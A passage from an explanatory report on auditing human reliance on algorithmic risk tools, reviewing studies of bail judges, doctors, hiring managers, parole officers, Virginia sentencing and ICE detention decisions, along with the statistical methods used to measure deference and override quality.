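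*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids the problem in a study of bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation and some details that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and a description of the charges. Judges generally decided from this report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

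They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Some of those overrides may reflect caution or leniency and nothing else. A judge can agree with the algorithm about who is riskier than whom and still want to release fewer people than its designers did. To set such differences aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who releases 80% of defendants is compared with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores:

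Effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both rates count only released people. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but uses a different cutoff scores zero. A positive score means her choices about whom to release were worse than the algorithm's.

The judge's own rate is in the court records. The study used the way the court assigned cases to estimate the algorithm's rate. The court ran day and night with judges on rotation, so among people arrested at the same time and place, which judge a defendant got was close to chance. Each judge therefore saw much the same mix of people. If a judge releases every defendant below a certain score, the outcome is known for everyone in that group. Since her defendants resemble everyone else's, the group's misconduct rate is also the rate the algorithm would have if it released everyone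 below that score.

No judge releases everyone, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate what the misconduct rate would be if one did. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a straight line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing. Repeating this at other score cut-offs produced a curve of the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate, and they compared each judge with that curve. Because a judge with a few hundred cases can land above or below the curve by chance, they adjusted for sampling error before estimating what share of judges did worse than the algorithm.

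The study estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. At the judges' existing release rates, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The study also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants.

The comparison with a lottery is the less certain of the two. The standard error on the 69% is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved. If 14.7% would have misbehaved had everyone been released, the rate among detained defendants would have been roughly 9%. Strangely, that would mean judges were detaining safer people than they released. But the 14.7% is uncertain enough that the rate for detained defendants could be as high as 20%.

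The comparison with the algorithm is more robust, though it depends on extrapolating a line beyond most of the data. Angelova and colleagues also tried extrapolating only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, and made the assumptions most favourable to the judges about everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without using random assignment, they could conclude only that the share was between 0% and 98%.

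### Plenty of discretion and little to show for it

The advice in this court was not binding. Judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, so by the limit in the previous section, influence in those cases was at most 0.46. The advice did have some effect, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. But most of these judges made worse decisions than the tool when they overrode it, so frequent overrides don't prove that oversight is healthy.

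A judge's override rate also does not show whether the judge decides well. Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The two groups overrode at similar rates, for defendants with similar scores, and reacted almost identically where the recommendation changed. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a model for each group to predict its decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, and the two models performed about equally well. The stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else influenced the weaker judges was mostly noise.

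Recent cases were one source of noise in the weaker judges' decisions. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rates hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones also put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, and less on race.

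This method would be hard to use for disciplining judges. Most of the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise, and the stronger group is defined loosely, as every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Skill does seem to persist, though. Judges whose predicted misconduct rate was 1 point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of their cases were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

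### Do the decisions contain anything the tool lacks?

A person can be less accurate than a tool overall and still have useful information that the tool lacks. Suppose a patient's risk depends partly on test results and partly on what the patient says in conversation, and the tool has only the test results. A doctor who weighs the test results badly but listens well may be less accurate than the tool on average. Her decisions would still contain information that no algorithm could get from the test results.

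Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed a test for this. The hypothesis to reject is that, once we know the tool's inputs X, the human decision Ŷ carries no further information about the outcome Y:

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

To run the test, an analyst pairs cases with identical inputs and swaps the two human decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the decisions contain no information beyond the inputs, the swaps should raise accuracy about as often as they lower it. The analyst repeats this, say, 1,000 times and counts how often the shuffled decisions are at least as accurate as the real ones. If that almost never happens, the person was using information outside X.

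Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel at three hospitals. The tool was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for items such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days of being sent home.

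| Who or what decides | Patients admitted | Decisions correct | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

A simple rule that admits everyone with a score above 2 would have been right more often than the doctors and missed few of the patients who needed care. Yet the doctors passed a test of whether their decisions drew on information beyond the score's inputs. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair changed the number of errors in 44. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have a bad outcome and sent the other one home, compared with about 22 expected from guessing. Doctors can ask, for example, whether a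 patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

The result may slightly overstate how well the doctors decided. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that affect the outcome. An admitted patient might have an urgent procedure that they would have managed without if sent home, and the study would count that admission as correct. In these hospitals, a specialist usually decides on the procedure instead of the emergency doctor, which reduces the problem.

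For our purposes, passing the test is more informative than failing it. If reviewers pass, something other than the recommendation is usefully influencing at least some of their decisions. If they fail, they may be following the tool every time, which would mean they treat identical inputs identically and leave no differing decisions to swap. They may also be overriding the tool at random, or the tool may already have all the useful information.

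The test also doesn't show where human judgment is useful. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, find that people can improve predictions for particular kinds of cases even where algorithms beat them on average, and that those cases can be identified in advance. An office could then invite overrides for those cases and discourage them elsewhere.

### Managers who hired against the test

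Selective labels affect hiring too, because an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The main outcome was how long hires stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, after the firm had paid for weeks of training.

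The study counted an exception whenever a manager passed over a green applicant to hire a yellow one from the same pool, or passed over a green or yellow applicant to hire a red one. It divided the exceptions by the largest number possible in that pool, so that having few green applicants would not by itself make a manager seem to defy the ratings. The average exception rate across pools was 22%.

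Among 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher had workers whose job tenures were 6% to 7% shorter. The comparisons were between managers at the same location, and the fullest version also took account of the mix of applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew better, those who made more of them should have had workers who stayed longer.

A manager might still have had a good reason, such as an unusually weak set of green applicants that month. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by looking at applicants who were passed over but hired there in a later month. Green and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed roughly 12% to 14% longer than the red one did. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. This check provides some of the missing outcomes, but only for applicants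 the firm eventually hired.

The data also do not record job offers, so a green applicant who turned the job down looks the same as one whom the manager rejected. The main result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this problem should be less common.

Managers who made many exceptions chose worse on the whole, though not every exception was necessarily a mistake. In the bail court, by contrast, judges who often overrode the algorithm did no worse than the rest.

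### Parole officers who asked for more supervision

A study of parole in Georgia looks more encouraging. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people whose risk scores lay next to a cut-off between supervision levels. (Powell works for the state department that supervises them.) Officers chose a stricter level than the tool recommended in 1,254 cases and a more lenient one in 941. The share of people with a new arrest within three years was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower where officers chose the stricter level than where they followed the tool, depending on which other factors the analysis held constant. There was no clear difference where they chose the more lenient level.

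Officers did not pick these people at random. Assamidanov and Powell argue that their estimate is conservative because officers raised supervision for people they thought more dangerous. This is only partly convincing, because the people under stricter supervision had more past arrests for violence but were also slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drug and property offences, which might make a new arrest less likely whatever the officer did. The paper describes the assignment of officers to parolees as random, but its main estimates compare people with and without an override, and random assignment of officers does not make those groups alike.

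Even if the effect is real, it may be due more to closer supervision than to officers' judgment about who needed it. If closer supervision helps everyone near the cut-off, officers would have got the same result by choosing among them at random. To credit their judgment, we would need to know that supervision helped the people they chose more than it would have helped others with the same score. The null result for lenient overrides is also ambiguous. Officers may have identified people who could safely go without the extra supervision, or that supervision may do little for anyone at that level.

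In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) studied the narrower question of whether overrides improve prediction. They looked at the US federal system, where officers can also change a person's risk level, and found that the changes did not improve prediction. Both results can be true, because an officer may be bad at predicting who will reoffend and still do some good by watching people more closely.

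### What an outcome can't grade

All of these methods need a measurable outcome, but a benefits office that pays a false claim may never learn that it was false. The office could investigate a random sample of the claims it would otherwise have paid, which costs money but shows directly which of them were false. If it assigns claims to caseworkers more or less by chance, it could also copy the bail study. However, that study had 62 decision-makers and nearly 38,000 cases, which few offices can match, and the method requires some caseworkers to approve almost every claim.

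Some decisions can't be judged by a single outcome. The bail judges had one narrow legal task, to release most people while limiting missed court dates and new arrests. Angelova and colleagues say their approach suits sentencing poorly, because a sentencing judge may pursue several aims at once and the tool often covers only some of them. A judge who accepts a higher risk of reoffending to keep a family together would appear to have predicted that risk badly.

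Angelova and colleagues tested whether the same complaint applies to bail, where the weaker judges might have cared mainly about violent crime and little about missed court dates. They tried several definitions of misconduct, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Within every group defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse. The more accurate judges also tended to be racially fairer, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness. Hoffman and colleagues similarly checked whether managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster, and found no sign of it in output per hour.

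These checks can rule out only the aims that somebody measured. If a judge overrides the tool out of mercy for a defendant with a sick parent, the override still counts as an error. But that judge is plainly not deferring to the tool, so overrides that do poorly on the measured outcomes are no evidence that its advice has become binding.

Grading overrides from a single period also can't show whether people rely more on an algorithm when it is more reliable. The bail study covers only one version of the algorithm, so it doesn't show whether judges would have relied more on a better one. An office that revised its tool could grade the overrides again afterwards, provided it kept assigning cases in the same way.

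The method is weakest where people hardly ever override, which is also where the suspicion of rubber-stamping is strongest. With 50 overrides and a misconduct rate of 15%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so good and bad judgment would be hard to tell apart. An office that overrides 5% of recommendations can pool several years of cases, but pooling would help much less with the tool US immigration officers use to decide whom to detain. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers almost never released someone against the tool's recommendation. There were too few of these overrides to grade, but the article suggests, based on their rarity, that officers may have lacked the independence to make them.

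## Jumps in decisions at score thresholds

An auditor can test whether a tool's recommendations influence decisions by comparing cases on either side of the score threshold, even in an office where nobody ever overrides the tool. Suppose a bail tool scores defendants from 0 to 100 and recommends detention from 60 points upward. A defendant with 59 points and one with 60 are nearly alike, and may differ only by one missed court date from years ago. But the judge sees "release" next to the first and "detain" next to the second. If judges detain far more people at 60 than at 59, the most likely reason is the recommendation.

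Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity. It needs no record of how defendants later behaved, so it avoids the selective labels problem.

### Reading the jump

The analyst plots the share of defendants whom judges detain at each score. That share usually rises with the score anyway, because judges can see for themselves much of what makes a person risky. The analyst therefore fits one line to the scores below the threshold and another to the scores above it, and measures the gap between them at the threshold.

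Suppose the recommendation switches from release to detention for every defendant who crosses the threshold, and the detention rate there rises from 40% to 52%. The people just below show how often judges detain when the tool recommends release, which is P(D(0) = 1) in the notation of the first section. The people just above show P(D(1) = 1). So

Influence at the threshold = 0.52 − 0.40 = 0.12

If the advice were binding, judges would detain almost nobody just below the threshold and almost everybody just above it, so the jump in the detention rate would be close to 1.

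Override rates give the same result here. Judges overrode 40% of the recommendations to release and 48% of the recommendations to detain, and 1 − 0.40 − 0.48 = 0.12. This subtraction would be misleading across the whole range of scores, because the people a tool recommends detaining differ from those it recommends releasing.

Sometimes the recommendation itself switches only in part. The court might have a separate rule that recommends detention for certain violent charges whatever the score, and another that recommends release for people who are seriously ill. Perhaps 20% of defendants just below the threshold then arrive with the word "detain", and 80% of those just above it. Crossing the threshold changed the recommendation in only 60% of cases, so the analyst divides by that share:

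Influence = jump in decisions / jump in recommendations = 0.12 / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.20

The result describes only the people whose recommendation depends on which side of the threshold they fall. It also relies on the assumption that crossing the threshold affects decisions only through the recommendation.

The estimate needs many cases near the threshold. With 400 defendants on each side, a measured jump of 12 percentage points could reflect a true jump of about 5 to 19 points. The analyst can get more cases by including scores further from the threshold, but then the estimate depends more on the fitted lines having the right shape.

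### Kentucky's new recommendation and old score

Many tools deliver a score and a recommendation together, so a change in decisions could come from either. Albright (2025) separates the two in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* by studying Kentucky, which had a risk score for years before it had a recommendation.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer, who works for the court, interviews the defendant and phones a judge, normally within a day. From March 2011 the officers used a form with 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, a past conviction for escape added 3, having no verified local address added 2, and a past felony conviction added 1. A score of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Officers told judges the risk level but not the points. The judge then took a few minutes to decide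 whether the defendant had to put up money to leave jail.

A law that took effect on June 8, 2011 kept the form unchanged but recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, and "flight risk" was enough. The legislature was asking for a large change, since 90% of cases were low or moderate risk and judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. To match existing practice, the law would have had to recommend lenient bail only below 4 points instead of below 14.

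Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The court records included the risk level but not the point total, so Albright recalculated it from the separate items. The same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. Albright excluded those offences so that a change in who was arrested would not look like a change in how judges decided.

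After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the high-risk threshold than just above it, where judges granted it in 16% of cases. The recommendation may not explain the whole jump, because two other things change between 13 and 14 points. The judge hears "high" instead of "moderate", and the share of defendants with a past felony conviction rises from about 40% to about 60%. Both differences existed before the law, when the jump was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier jump leaves 6.2 points as a first estimate of the recommendation's effect.

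That estimate may be too high. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. If some judges had not been hearing the level, the jump before the law understates the effect of the word "high". Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation stays the same.

| Where the jump occurs | What changes there after the law | Jump in lenient bail before the law | After | Difference |
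|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 13 and 14 points | Level and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between 5 and 6 points | Level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

If the level has the same effect whenever a judge hears it, the ratio of 7.9 to 9.9 implies that judges had been hearing it in about 80% of cases. The other 20% can explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, so the recommendation raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30% to 40% of the rate just above the threshold. This range leaves out sampling error, which is considerable because the data from before the law cover less than three months.

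A rise of 30% to 40% is large for the defendants concerned, but it amounts to an influence of about 0.05 or 0.06. Even with the recommendation, judges still required money in roughly seven out of ten cases just below the threshold. This comparison is between a lenient recommendation and none at all, and a choice between two opposite recommendations might have changed more decisions. The advice was not binding across the state as a whole either. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges did so in more than 70% of these cases and others almost never.

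### Why judges responded to advice that told them nothing new

Kentucky's bail recommendations could do little to change decisions in the obvious way, by giving judges new information about the case. A judge who already knew that a defendant was rated "moderate risk" learned nothing more about the defendant from being told that the state recommends lenient bail for moderate risk.

The clearest example is people charged with a misdemeanour who had zero points, meaning they had no past convictions or missed court dates. Any judge could tell within seconds that they were low risk. Albright compared them with high-risk defendants before and after the law and found that their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

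Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the criticism a judge would face if lenient bail turned out to be a mistake. That mistake is visible, whereas nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved. Suppose that a judge receives 1 unit of criticism for detaining someone and 8 for a visible mistake, that money bail leads to detention half the time, and that this defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct. The expected criticism is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for money bail and 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 for lenient bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation halves the criticism for a visible mistake to 4, the expected criticism for lenient bail falls to 0.4 and the judge chooses it, even though her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

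The mechanism resembles the one McLaughlin and Spiess proposed, except that following the advice makes a mistake less bad for the decision-maker, whereas in theirs going against it makes a mistake worse. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that some of the blame may pass from the judge to the legislature.

The results are also consistent with judges treating the recommendation as policy. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the statute made release without secured bond the presumptive default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge might comply because she thinks a legislature is entitled to set such defaults, without worrying about bad publicity. Both explanations predict more lenient bail below the threshold and no change above it, so the jump is not evidence for one over the other. The direct evidence that judges were thinking about blame is anecdotal. Albright cites a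 report that New York judges routinely said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to, but a judge who regarded the law as binding might say the same.

If the policy explanation is right, the judges were deferring to the legislature, and the tool only sorted defendants into the groups the legislature had named. An auditor should therefore find out who set the threshold and what staff think it means before treating a jump as evidence of deference to an algorithm.

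### The same recommendation in different courtrooms

Albright (2024), in an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, also compared the effect by race. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. These estimates compare cases before and after the law, use high-risk defendants as the comparison group, and cover every score below 14. Before the law, judges granted lenient bail to low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races at similar rates. Afterwards, the rates differed by about 10 points, even though both groups had received the same recommendation.

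Most of this gap came from differences between judges. When Albright estimated each judge's response to the law separately, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, but in a handful more than 30% are. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less to the recommendation.

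Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may expect the recommendation to give them less political cover. That is possible, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant after accounting for whether a county is rural. Whatever the reason, a statewide estimate of influence averages over courts where the recommendation mattered a lot and courts where it hardly mattered.

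### Sentencing in Virginia

Courts across Virginia have used a risk tool since July 2002 when sentencing people for drug, larceny and fraud felonies. The legislature wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. If a defendant scores below the threshold, the judge receives a cover sheet with the box "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" ticked. The alternative, which officials call diversion, is usually probation, but for someone facing prison it can also be a shorter jail term.

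In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that defendants just above the threshold were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and that their sentences were about 23% longer. In the *Online Appendix* to a later version, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) estimated the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.3 months, so the effect could be small or quite large.

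Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and a prosecutor or probation officer fills in the form early enough for both sides to know the result while they negotiate. Some of the 6-point jump may therefore reflect prosecutors offering better deals because of that result, rather than decisions by judges.

Overall, judges diverted 44% of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion and 16% of those whom it did not. They therefore declined 56% of the recommendations. It would be tempting to subtract 16 from 44 and conclude that the recommendation settles 28 decisions in every 100. But people with low scores tend to have shorter criminal records, and many would have received lenient sentences without the tool. Near the threshold, where the two groups are alike, the gap in incarceration was only 6 points. (The figures are not strictly comparable, because some people who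 receive diversion still go to jail for a while.)

Many of the departures from the advice favored young defendants. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the score, whereas five or more past terms of adult incarceration add only 9, yet courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Among people with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive diversion, whether or not the tool recommended it. Their sentences were about 23% shorter, according to the appendix. The judges were pursuing an aim that the tool leaves out rather than correcting a bad prediction, since young people do reoffend more often.

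Stevenson and Doleac also looked for signs that judges were catching errors. They built their own prediction of reoffending and tested whether judges departed from the advice more often when that prediction gave them reason to, but found no evidence that they did. This check is weak because their prediction hardly improves on the official score. In the appendix, their model ranked a person who reoffended above one who did not 59% of the time, compared with 58% for the official tool and 50% for guessing. Judges could therefore have made many good corrections that the check failed to detect.

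Judges appeared to use the tool less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that they did not find it useful. The judges may have been right, since the published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) found no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration. Using a weak tool less is sensible, but the decline does not show that judges respond to changes in a tool's reliability, because Virginia kept the same form until 2013. An office could test for that by comparing the jump before and after it revised its tool.

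### Nudged scores and other rules at the same threshold

A jump measures influence only if the people on either side of the threshold are alike. They may not be if whoever fills in the form knows where the threshold is.

Suppose that 500 defendants should score 59 points and 500 should score 60, and that judges ignore the recommendation and release 40% of each group. An officer chooses 100 people at 60 who look so harmless that any judge would release them, and lowers their scores to 59 by resolving a doubtful answer in each person's favour. Judges now release 300 of the 600 people at 59, or 50%, and 100 of the 400 people at 60, or 25%. The analyst estimates the recommendation's influence at 0.25 when it is actually zero.

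Nudging of this kind tends to leave too many cases on one side of the threshold and too few on the other, as with the 600 and 400 here. It may also produce jumps at the threshold in things that a recommendation cannot change, such as age or past convictions. In Virginia, uneven counts are hard to interpret because so many items on the form are worth a multiple of three points that the scores bunch up everywhere. Stevenson and Doleac therefore relied mainly on checking for jumps in case characteristics, and found no significant jump in race, gender, age, offence, recent convictions or the guideline sentence.

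Kentucky's threshold fails that test, since past felony convictions jump there by about 20 percentage points. But the jump was nearly as large before the law, when officers had no recommendation to aim at. Albright subtracted the earlier jump, which also removed the effect of any nudging that had been going on all along. The subtraction would not remove nudging that began because the law gave officers a reason to do it.

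Other rules that take effect at the same threshold can cause a jump even if nobody has manipulated the scores. If a benefits office sends all claims with 60 points or more to a stricter team, investigations will jump at 60 even if nobody on that team reads the recommendation. Dividing by the change in recommendations does not solve the problem, because every claim that crosses the threshold also changes team. The analyst needs a period or an office in which only one of the two rules applied. The months before June 2011 were such a period for the word "high" in Kentucky.

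### Cases far from the threshold

The jump describes only people near the threshold, who may be a small and unusual part of the caseload. Albright's before-and-after comparison, which also covers other scores, put the rise in lenient bail at about 10 percentage points for people with a score of 13 and about 15 percentage points for people with a score of 0. The difference between scores could be much greater in an office where staff see the exact score. A judge who knows that a defendant scored 59 may give little weight to a "release" recommendation because the score is so close to the threshold, but follow the tool without question at 15 or 95. That judge's decisions would show a small jump even though the tool determined most of them.

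A judge can also follow the score and ignore the recommendation. Suppose she detains everyone who scores 70 or more, regardless of what else is in the file. Her decisions don't jump at 60, where the recommendation changes, so the recommendation's measured influence there is zero, even though the score determines every decision she makes. An analyst could detect this by checking each judge's decisions separately for jumps at other scores. If judges with different thresholds are combined in one graph, their jumps average out into a gradual slope.

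Even a jump close to 1 would not show that judges were wrong to follow the advice. Any rule with a threshold treats near neighbours differently, though it may look absurd to release a defendant with 59 points and detain one with 60. If nothing in either file helps to tell the two apart, following the recommendation is at least consistent. If the second file contains good evidence that the score is too high, following the recommendation to detain is automation bias. The jump could be the same size in both situations, because the threshold marks where the recommendation changes, not which recommendations are wrong.

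## Decisions before and after a tool is introduced or changed

A date can serve as a threshold, much as a score can. If an office switches on a tool over a weekend, Monday's claims should be much like Friday's, so a sudden change in decisions is probably related to the tool. This comparison covers the whole caseload instead of only the cases near a score threshold, but it is easier to get wrong because offices usually change other things at the same time.

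An auditor might compare decisions before and after a tool arrives, its rules change, or its users come under new pressure, such as an election. The first comparison is between advice and no advice, so a small effect may only mean that staff already made the decisions the tool recommends. A rule change gives similar cases different recommendations, so comparing decisions before and after it comes closer to measuring the difference between D(1) and D(0) in the first section. If only the pressure changes, the tool is as accurate as before, so any rise in agreement with it needs another explanation.

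### What else changed that month

All these comparisons assume that decisions would have stayed much the same if the tool had not been introduced or changed. Suppose caseworkers investigate half of all claims from self-employed people and a tenth of the rest. In March, a fifth of claims come from the self-employed, so the overall investigation rate is 18%. In April, the office introduces its tool, and a new law lets more self-employed people claim, which doubles their share of claims to two-fifths. The investigation rate rises to 26%, although no caseworker has changed how she treats either group.

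Decisions can also shift because the staff change. If two lenient caseworkers retire in March and stricter ones replace them, investigations rise in April whatever the tool recommends. A single reform can also change both the advice and the caseload, as Kentucky's 2011 bail law did by also changing whom the police arrested.

One safeguard is to look only at a few weeks on either side of the date, since laws and staff usually change more slowly than software. But a short period contains fewer cases, and it may catch people while the tool is still a novelty. Another safeguard is to find a similar office that did not get the tool and compare the two changes:

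Effect = (rate after − rate before, with the tool) − (rate after − rate before, without it)

If investigations rose by 8 percentage points in the office with the tool and by 7 in the other, the tool accounts for about 1 point. This comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the two offices would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

### The same rate, different people

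A tool can also change many decisions without changing the overall rate. In this example, an office investigates 200 of every 1,000 claims both before and after its tool arrives:

| Claims | Number | Investigated before | Investigated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 300 | 100 | 180 |
| Low score | 700 | 100 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

For every 1,000 claims, caseworkers now investigate 80 more high-scoring claims and 80 fewer low-scoring ones. If the claims are otherwise alike, at least 160 in every 1,000 now get a different decision. The analyst can see this only by working out what score each earlier claim would have received, which requires the old files.

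Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's sentencing tool led to longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores, but they detected no overall reduction in incarceration. An official who checked only the total might have concluded that judges were ignoring the tool.

### A bail score in Texas

Travis County, Texas, piloted a bail score for some months before January 14, 2013, when the share of defendants with a score rose by about 80 percentage points. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compares defendants who arrived at the jail just before that date with those who arrived just after. A pretrial officer calculated the score from the defendant's age, missed court dates, earlier time in jail, employment, housing and drug use, then rated the defendant as low, moderate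 or high risk and often added a recommendation. A judge could release the defendant without money bail, set an amount to pay, or refuse release.

The county had not publicised the exact date, so defendants were unlikely to have timed their arrests around it, and the number of arrivals did not jump on January 14. Of 21 checks for sudden changes in the kinds of defendants and cases, only two showed statistically significant changes, and both were close to zero. Sloan and colleagues also reran the analysis as if the policy had begun on each of 910 earlier dates. About 98% of those dates gave a smaller estimated effect on release without money bail than the real date did.

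Release without money bail rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the share of defendants the county held for more than two days fell by about 3 points. If the policy affected only the defendants who received a score, release without money bail rose by about 4 to 6 points among them.

In the published version, Sloan and colleagues (2025) report that neither effect lasted beyond two months. The county kept using the tool, so if judges had continued to follow it as they did in January, release rates should have stayed at their new level. Pretrial staff told the researchers that judges had received training around the start date, and that early enthusiasm might explain the short-lived effect. Judges may also have decided that the scores were not very useful.

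The evidence that the effect faded is weaker than the evidence for the initial jump, because it compares whole months, during which other things could have changed. Even so, the timing of an evaluation matters a great deal. An evaluator who stopped counting in early March would have reported that the tool changed bail decisions, while one who compared 2012 with 2014 might have found no effect.

### Immigration detention after June 5, 2017

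US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases proceed. Since 2012, they have had a software tool that is supposed to assess flight risk and danger to the public, and that could recommend detention, release, or referral to a supervisor. On June 5, 2017, ICE altered the tool so that it could no longer recommend release for anyone and referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. After that, it recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. People may follow a new tool because they have found that it predicts well, but that would not explain officers following this change.

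*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions before and after that date. Releases, with or without bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, even though the tool now recommended detention for many more people. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice.

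The people ICE arrested on June 6 were presumably no more dangerous than those it arrested on June 4. ICE had changed the software to detain more people, so better prediction cannot explain why officers kept agreeing with the tool's recommendations. If the tool would have recommended releasing a person on June 4 and detaining the same person on June 6, an officer who agreed both times was not responding to that person's risk. The officer could defend both decisions only by arguing that ICE was entitled to change how much risk it would accept.

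Evans and Koulish (2020), the first researchers to access the algorithm, argue in *Manipulating Risk* that political preferences drove its recommendations in general. Hausman concludes that lower-level officials may do little to adjust their reliance to a tool's performance. In the first section's terms, their responsiveness to reliability was low.

Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of the recommendations to detain. In many cases, they may have agreed with the tool only because they already preferred detention, but that preference cannot explain why releases fell after the change. Some people whom officers or supervisors would have released under the old rules stayed in custody under the new ones.

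A fall of 5 percentage points in releases does not rule out the claim that the advice was close to binding, because the new rules could affect only people whose recommendation changed, and ICE would have detained many of them anyway. If the new rules switched the recommendation to detention for 20 people in every 100, five fewer releases would mean an influence of 0.25 among those 20. If they switched it for only 10, the influence would be 0.5.

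Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from the effect of changes to the tool's flight-risk scores. More accurate scores would have given officers some reason to follow the tool, but they would hardly have justified detaining everyone. The data also lacked demographic information, so Hausman could not check whether the change affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others. The comparison assumes nothing else changed suddenly on June 5. A new administration had taken office in January, so comparing 2016 with 2018 would have mixed the effects of the software change with those of the administration's other immigration policies.

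The main alternative explanation is that officers were obeying their superiors, and the tool only conveyed what those superiors wanted. An ICE officer who noticed that "release" had disappeared from the screen could reasonably infer that management wanted fewer releases. Supervisors also reversed more of the releases that officers did order, which fits this explanation. Frontline staff can change their behaviour in response to management without any algorithm. Hausman cites research by Mummolo on police in New York, who made fewer street stops after the department required more paperwork for each one.

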